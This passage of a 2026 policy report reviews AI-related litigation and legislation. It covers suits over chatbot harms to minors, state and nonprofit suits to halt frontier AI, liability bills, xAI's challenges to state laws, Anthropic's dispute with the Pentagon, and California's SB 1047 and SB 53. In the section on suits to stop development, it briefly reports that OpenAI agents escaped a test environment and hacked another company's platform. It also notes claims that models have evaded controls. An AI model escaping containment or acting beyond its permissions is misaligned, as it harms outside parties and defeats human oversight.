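Both companies have added protections since the suits began, but lawsuits were not the only pressure on them at the time.

| Date | Company | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Hotline messages, notices after an hour of use, tighter limits for minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers | Texas families had sued that week |
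| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity summaries for parents | The company had promised parental controls in December |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI | Reminders to take a break | The Raines had not yet sued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines had sued in August, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended chats for under-18s | More families had sued, and senators had proposed a ban |
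| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is a minor | A California chatbot law had just taken effect |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails | Florida had sued in June |

The timing suggests that the suits hastened some of these changes. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis weighed heavily on it. But safety features take more than a day to build, so Character must have begun work on its October 2024 changes before Garcia filed. The company said it had been investing in safety for months. When it barred minors from open-ended chats a year later, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

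Meta is a rough comparison. In August 2025 it told its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers, after Reuters published internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children. Press coverage and senators' letters were enough to prompt that change. Internal emails could show how much the lawsuits contributed to changes at Character and OpenAI, as they did for tobacco, but the Garcia case settled before a trial could make Character's emails public.

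Parental controls and age checks also would not have protected many of the people in the lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died in five wrongful death suits as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. OpenAI has retrained its models to respond better to distressed users of any age, which may matter more, but outsiders cannot easily measure the effect. And a company can withdraw any voluntary safeguard when the lawsuits stop.

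### Suits to stop development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after opening a criminal inquiry. He alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, addicted young users and gave information to school shooters. On September 28 he asked a Highlands County judge for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

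OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion probably did not cause the pause, because OpenAI already had a strong reason to stop after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform in July.

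Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) that Uthmeier has broad standing under the state's consumer protection law. The remedy is the harder problem. Because the law is aimed at deceptive and unfair trade, a judge could readily forbid OpenAI to make misleading safety claims to Floridians. An order about how a California company trains a model it has not yet sold to anyone would go much further.

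Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. Seven have Republican attorneys general, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes. The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised safety it did not provide, and they borrow from state consumer protection cases against Meta. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No accepted test can establish that, so the order might amount to a ban.

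On November 12 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt development of the most advanced models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute that lets judges stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building self-improving AI and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

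The plaintiffs face several obstacles:

- **Standing.** Since 2004 a private party has had to show that the unfair practice cost it money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's harms, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.
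- **An unlawful act.** No statute forbids training a powerful model, so the nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or use of property. A California appeals court upheld such a claim against lead paint makers in 2017. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021, partly because it would have made judges into regulators.
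- **Proof of future harm.** Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentator sympathetic to stricter rules, finds the evidence that models have evaded controls credible but calls the claims about human extinction speculative.
- **Abstention.** California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to run an industry or settle complex economic policy.

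The nonprofits' best evidence comes from the defendants. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. His estimate does not prove that harm is coming, but Anthropic would find it awkward to call the danger imaginary. A judge who accepted part of the case might order something narrower than a halt, such as limits on testing agents with internet access, because incidents have already happened in those tests.

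### Illinois SB 3444

While these suits were multiplying, OpenAI backed a bill to limit a different kind of liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, by the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham, covers catastrophes, which it defines as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. These include disasters in which someone uses AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A frontier developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

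Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill has no way to enforce the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told her that a company's state of mind usually doesn't affect its liability when its activity is highly dangerous. To prove recklessness, victims would generally have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it, so a developer that merely tested badly would escape liability.

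Because of the threshold, a developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths could owe damages to every family, while one whose carelessness led to 100 might owe nothing. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear plants, the bill does not set up a fund to compensate victims.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The best argument for a liability shield is that no company could pay for a disaster on this scale. As with nuclear plants, that is a better reason to require insurance than to grant immunity.

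Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report dangerous incidents. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress. According to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, auditors could check whether the plans worked.

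Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, because Illinois had been stricter about AI than most states. Companies and legislators later negotiated over safety rules for frontier developers in another bill, SB 315.

### Bills on chatbots and children

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, which would end the defense nationwide that they are services. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, and companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. States could still pass stricter laws. Congress has not passed the bill.

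California has gone furthest among the states. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to chatbots designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a published procedure for handling suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. They must also remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable steps to keep it from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

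Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and several allies withdrew their support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it, while OpenAI welcomed the result. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The same day he vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use. He also signed AB 316, which prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though a company can still dispute causation.

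Common Sense Media then sought to put its proposals on the ballot, and OpenAI filed a competing measure. They merged the two measures in January 2026. The joint version would require companies to estimate users' ages, apply protections to minors, stop targeting minors with advertising and submit to independent safety audits. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

The merger spared OpenAI an expensive contest against a popular charity and gave the charity a rich ally. As in Philip Morris's bargain with health groups, the market leader helped to write rules that its competitors would also have to follow. OpenAI already had age estimation and parental controls, so it had less to build than a smaller rival. But the agreement bound nobody until voters or legislators adopted its terms.

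### Could damages make AI safer?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on liability bills, thinks lawmakers should expand liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he notes that a developer earns the profits from a risky model while the public bears most of the danger. Negligence law will not correct this, he argues, because courts ask whether a developer skipped a known precaution, and nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. He would treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

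Strict liability alone would not work for a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves no court to hear the case. Weil proposes charging companies for that risk in advance, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $1 billion. The same kind of failure also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would cost the developer $1 million on average. To make the developer also pay for the expected loss from the disaster, a court would have to award $1 billion / 0.05 = $20 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. A $100 million safeguard that halved both risks would save the developer $0.5 million under ordinary damages but about $500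 million under Weil's rule.

The plan has a constitutional problem because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in this example they are a thousand times as large. An award of nine times the ordinary damages would be $180 million, and its expected cost of $9 million would be less than 1% of the target. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies fair notice, but it might not satisfy the Court.

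Critics also say that courts act only after harm. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard economic treatment, concludes that liability works well when the injurer knows more than a regulator, and badly when the injurer cannot pay or can escape suit. AI developers know more about their models than any agency. But a bankrupt company cannot pay, and investigators may never trace a pathogen to the chatbot that helped design it. Weil's proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening before the worst one, which might not be the case.

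Because some companies could not pay damages, Weil would require liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, so that premiums would reward safer practices. But according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers will not sell enough coverage, a strict insurance requirement would in effect ban the most dangerous models, which some supporters of Weil's approach might welcome.

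Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, raises the opposite objection, arguing that juries would apply vague standards unpredictably and discourage useful products. In 2025 he proposed that private bodies set safety standards and certify developers, and that certified developers be protected from injury suits over their customers' misuse. This safe harbor would involve more checking than the one in SB 3444, as long as the certifiers did not compete for business by being lenient.

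Liability can also discourage a company from looking for danger, because plaintiffs may later show a jury any risk an employee wrote down, as happened to the cigarette makers. A statute that requires testing and publication partly solves this problem, since the company can't avoid creating a record by choosing not to test. Weil presents liability as one tool among several. It works better alongside required testing, because the test results give juries evidence and the threat of damages gives the company a reason to act on them.

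| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, 2024 to 2026 | An undisclosed settlement | An end to the case before an appeals court could rule | The settlement ended the case, but the 2025 order binds no other judge | Probably, by hastening limits on minors' use |
| *Raine* and the coordinated cases, since 2025 | Legal fees | No ruling yet | Undecided | Somewhat, through voluntary changes that OpenAI could reverse |
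| Suits to halt development, 2026 | Legal fees | No ruling yet | Undecided | Not so far, since OpenAI's pause had other likely causes |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | A published safety plan | Near-immunity for catastrophes, if it had passed | Experts expected it to fail | No, it had no means of enforcing the plan |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Notices, a suicide procedure and exposure to suits | Milder rules than the bill Newsom vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Somewhat, through duties that outsiders can check |
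| OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media, 2026 | $10 million and support for audits | An end to a rival ballot measure | It needed voters or legislators to take effect | Not by itself |

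## AI companies' lawsuits against governments

AI companies are mostly defendants in the copyright and injury cases, but two have also sued governments. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, sued California, Colorado and Minnesota to void state laws. Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March 2026, after the department blacklisted it in a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. By late November, xAI had not won a contested ruling against any of the three states, while Anthropic had won one case and lost another.

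### California's law on training data

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that offer generative AI to Californians. They must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to build each system. The law lists a dozen things to cover, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what kind;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
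- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the period over which the developer collected the data;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

An illustrator could learn from such a summary which collections to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the general statute on unfair business practices that the nonprofits are using in their suit to halt AI development.

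xAI sued three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law compels speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. It argued that the law takes property without compensation, because a trade secret is property and publishing it destroys its value. And it argued that the law is too vague for a company to know what it has to do. A developer could fairly ask how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

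Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue before anyone had enforced the law against it, because California would not promise not to do so. But according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found the property claim too abstract. xAI had to show that the particular facts the law would make it publish were trade secrets. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his broader finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the probable win that the *Winter* test requires.

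The property claim could still succeed with better evidence, as a similar claim by cigarette makers did. Massachusetts once required them to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. But an exact recipe is easier to defend as a secret than a general description of a company's data sources, which is all California requires.

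xAI appealed, and on November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse Bernal. California replied that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

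Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It covered software that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination based on race, sex and other protected traits. Businesses also had to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact and tell people when software had helped decide against them.

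xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). If so, a law that makes a developer change its model to avoid discriminatory results is telling the developer what to say. This argument is stronger for a chatbot that discusses politics than for software that ranks job applicants. An employer that rejects someone is making a decision, and civil rights laws have regulated such decisions for decades without violating employers' freedom of speech.

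On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. President Trump had ordered the department the previous December to challenge state AI laws, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it had not intervened in such a case before. The department argued that the law's requirement to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law also violated this guarantee by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

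The objection to rules on unintended differences applies well beyond AI. Federal employment law has forbidden some practices with unequal effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court has never held this prohibition unconstitutional, though Justice Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to face the question. The exemption for diversity was easier to attack, and Colorado could have deleted it and kept the rest of the law.

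Colorado in effect agreed not to enforce the statute while legislators rewrote it, so no judge ruled on these claims. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, his order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI did not have to request the injunction until 28 days after the state adopted new rules or a new law.

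Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The two laws compare as follows.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2026, later postponed to June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and the businesses using their systems | None beyond existing civil rights law |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Required, with annual reviews | Dropped |
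| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| What developers must tell the businesses they supply | Intended uses, limitations, training data and risks of discrimination | Intended uses, limitations and training data |
| What businesses owe the people affected | Notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a person | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, a chance to correct data, and review by a person |

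The new law keeps much of what an individual could use to challenge a decision, but drops the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. The change matters because a rejected applicant sees only her own result and cannot tell whether the software rejects women more often than men.

### Did xAI's suit change Colorado's law?

The campaign to change Colorado's law began soon after the law passed, before xAI sued. The governor signed the replacement five weeks after the suit, which may be why AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) presents it as an answer to the concerns that xAI and the Justice Department had raised.

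Polis had signed the 2024 statute with stated reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start date. A task force that Polis convened had been working for months when xAI sued, and had published its draft several weeks earlier, in March 2026. The draft already replaced the duty of care and the impact assessments with notices, explanations and human review, and the final law follows the same approach. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) also mentions efforts under way in April to amend the law.

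So the suit cannot explain what the new law contains, but it may have helped the law pass. Legislators who preferred the 2024 version now had to consider defending it against the federal government, with an attorney general who was skeptical of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The law firm expected that the suit might spur renewed efforts to amend the law. But the June 30 deadline was also pushing legislators to act. Without the suit, they would still have had that deadline, a finished draft and a governor who wanted it, and the 2024 law would probably have been weakened or postponed again. xAI's clearest gain was the promise not to enforce a law that was already likely to be replaced.

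### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were making sexualized pictures of real people, including children, and posting them on X. Minnesota then banned apps and websites that let users make fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on August 1, and companies that break it face fines of up to $500,000 per violation.

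xAI sued in July, arguing that the law restricts speech that the First Amendment protects. Minnesota answered that it had drawn the law narrowly, to curb sexual images that the people in them never agreed to, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Longworth (2026), in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*, describes this as another refusal, which suggests that xAI had already failed to get an emergency order. The company was appealing, according to KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026).

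Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardship heavily favored the state. Blocking the law would have harmed people whose pictures strangers could alter. The finding does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Minnesota has a useful precedent on that question. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its supreme court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech. But the 2026 law punishes the company whose tool made the image rather than the person who shared it, and a general image generator also makes many lawful pictures. xAI's best argument is probably that fines this large will lead companies to block lawful images too. Of the three laws xAI has challenged, this one most clearly protects people from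 serious harm, and an outsider can check compliance by asking the tool for a forbidden image.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

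The limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used its models.

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said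 that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Formal designations followed in early March. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood.

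### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because the department had designated it under two procurement laws. The first law, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in federal court in San Francisco. The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition and requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

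In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

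Lin's strongest evidence came from the government's conduct. The department had accepted the same two limits for two years and had granted Anthropic a top secret clearance. The day after the formal designation, the under secretary whose memo justified it wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Lin concluded that officials did not believe the company would sabotage its own model.

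The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict. On September 25 they ruled 2–1 for the government.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this does not require a bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic might train in behavior the military did not want, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department could not use models "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority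 held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

The two courts can both be right about the definitions, since the 2010 law requires an adversary and the 2018 law does not. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. Their views of why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Lin looked at the whole sequence of events, including posts in which Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". The appeals court majority reviewed a narrower order that excluded Claude from military systems, which is closer to an ordinary decision not to buy something. But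 a department that only wanted a different supplier could have canceled the contract, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the 2018 designation keeps Claude out of military systems, while Lin's ruling lifts the wider bans.

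### Can a lawsuit defend a safety commitment?

Most companies that challenge a government in court want fewer restrictions on what they sell, but Anthropic sued after insisting on restrictions of its own. A complete victory would still protect the company more than it would protect those restrictions. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose any AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to accept Anthropic's two restrictions. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The restrictions therefore apply to the military's use of Claude but not to its use of other companies' AI.

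The commitment also does not meet the test for a safety-relevant rule. Even Anthropic cannot check whether the military observes the limits, so outsiders cannot either. The company could drop the two remaining limits, as it had already agreed to drop others.

The effect on other suppliers may matter more. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat. If the ruling stands, suppliers that openly set limits will face a risk that suppliers without limits avoid. A win for Anthropic on rehearing would remove that risk. When gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson for accepting safety terms, the company had no legal recourse, because private customers may shop where they like. Anthropic had a case because its customer was the government, which the Constitution forbids from punishing critics.

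Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, accepts in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Elected officials do have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. That is a reason for Congress to write rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would bind every supplier and the department itself. That claim does not explain why the department needed to label a company a security risk instead of buying elsewhere.

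### Would the First Amendment void duties to disclose?

Anthropic argued that the government may not punish a company for what it says, while xAI argues that the government may not make a company speak. Courts could accept Anthropic's argument and reject xAI's, but both protect speech in ways that other people might come to value.

Anthropic's case shows the benefit most clearly. People who build AI systems know the most about their dangers, and they will say less if criticism can cost their employer its government business. Thirty-eight AI company employees told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks. Rules that compel speech can also put pressure on opinions, because a state that makes a platform explain its view of disinformation can easily go on to press for a different view. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that X, Musk's social media company,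 would probably win its challenge to parts of California's AB 587, which made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which supported X. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

The same reasoning could threaten almost any duty to disclose. Safety plans, test results and accident reports are all statements that a company might prefer not to make. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to prove that it had a compelling reason to require each one and no less restrictive way of achieving its aim. Few disclosure laws would survive, and most of what states now require of AI developers is disclosure. A broad ruling for xAI in the Ninth Circuit would bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

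In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Food makers print nutrition labels under similar rules, and in 2024 an appeals court relied on *Zauderer* to reject cigarette makers' free-speech challenge to picture warnings. But *Zauderer* was about a lawyer's advertisements, and companies argue that its test does not cover disclosures unrelated to advertising.

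AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as where their data came from and whether they paid for it. The Ninth Circuit could therefore uphold it without contradicting the ruling for X, which was based on the required disclosure of opinions about divisive subjects. Two outside briefs supporting California take a broader view of the stakes. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the brief filed by the institute, a Columbia University center that defends free speech. In that brief, the institute argues that transparency laws can break the companies' monopoly on information about their systems and help citizens make informed decisions. The other is Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined.

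Safety disclosures are more exposed to legal challenge than training-data summaries. A developer's tests and their results are facts, but its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position in a public controversy. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and accident records instead of general statements about danger. Outsiders could also check those disclosures more easily.

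| Suit | What the company gave | What it got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against California, since December 2025 | Legal fees | Nothing so far | The law is still in force, with an appeal pending | No, and a broad win could endanger other disclosure rules |
| xAI against Colorado, 2026 | Legal fees | A promise not to enforce the 2024 law | The 2024 law never took effect, and its replacement starts in January 2027 | No, the replacement dropped the duty to look for discrimination, though the task force had already proposed that |
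| xAI against Minnesota, since July 2026 | Legal fees | Nothing so far | The ban has been in force since August | No, a win would remove a rule that protects people |
| Anthropic in San Francisco, 2026 | Legal fees | An end to the wider bans | Yes so far, but the government can appeal | Not directly, though it protects companies that warn about risks |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Legal fees and military business | Nothing so far | The designation stands, with a request for rehearing pending | No, and the ruling makes limits on use riskier for other suppliers |

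## State safety laws for the most advanced models, negotiated with the companies

The state laws that xAI has challenged in court cover training data, discrimination and fake nude images. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the largest developers helped shape all three. A stricter bill is pending in Massachusetts. These measures grew out of a California bill, SB 1047, which most of the companies fought and the governor vetoed.

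### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. No model on the market was then that large. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

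If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that experts think even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

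OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, with OpenAI arguing that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier safety. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, thought California should "probably" pass it (GZERO Media, 2024). In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of them, and in August the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) charges that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker law. Anthropic did oppose the bill in July, but not in August.

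Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

### What California dropped

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. The report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, whistleblower protections and testing by outsiders. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

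| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent disasters | Reasonable care | None, but a developer must follow its own published safety plan |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, though developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Computing providers | Must identify their customers | Dropped |
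| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a shift from liability to transparency, which other states' bills also made. The audit requirement was the last major provision removed. According to CSIS, legislators added it in July 2025 and cut it from the final text.

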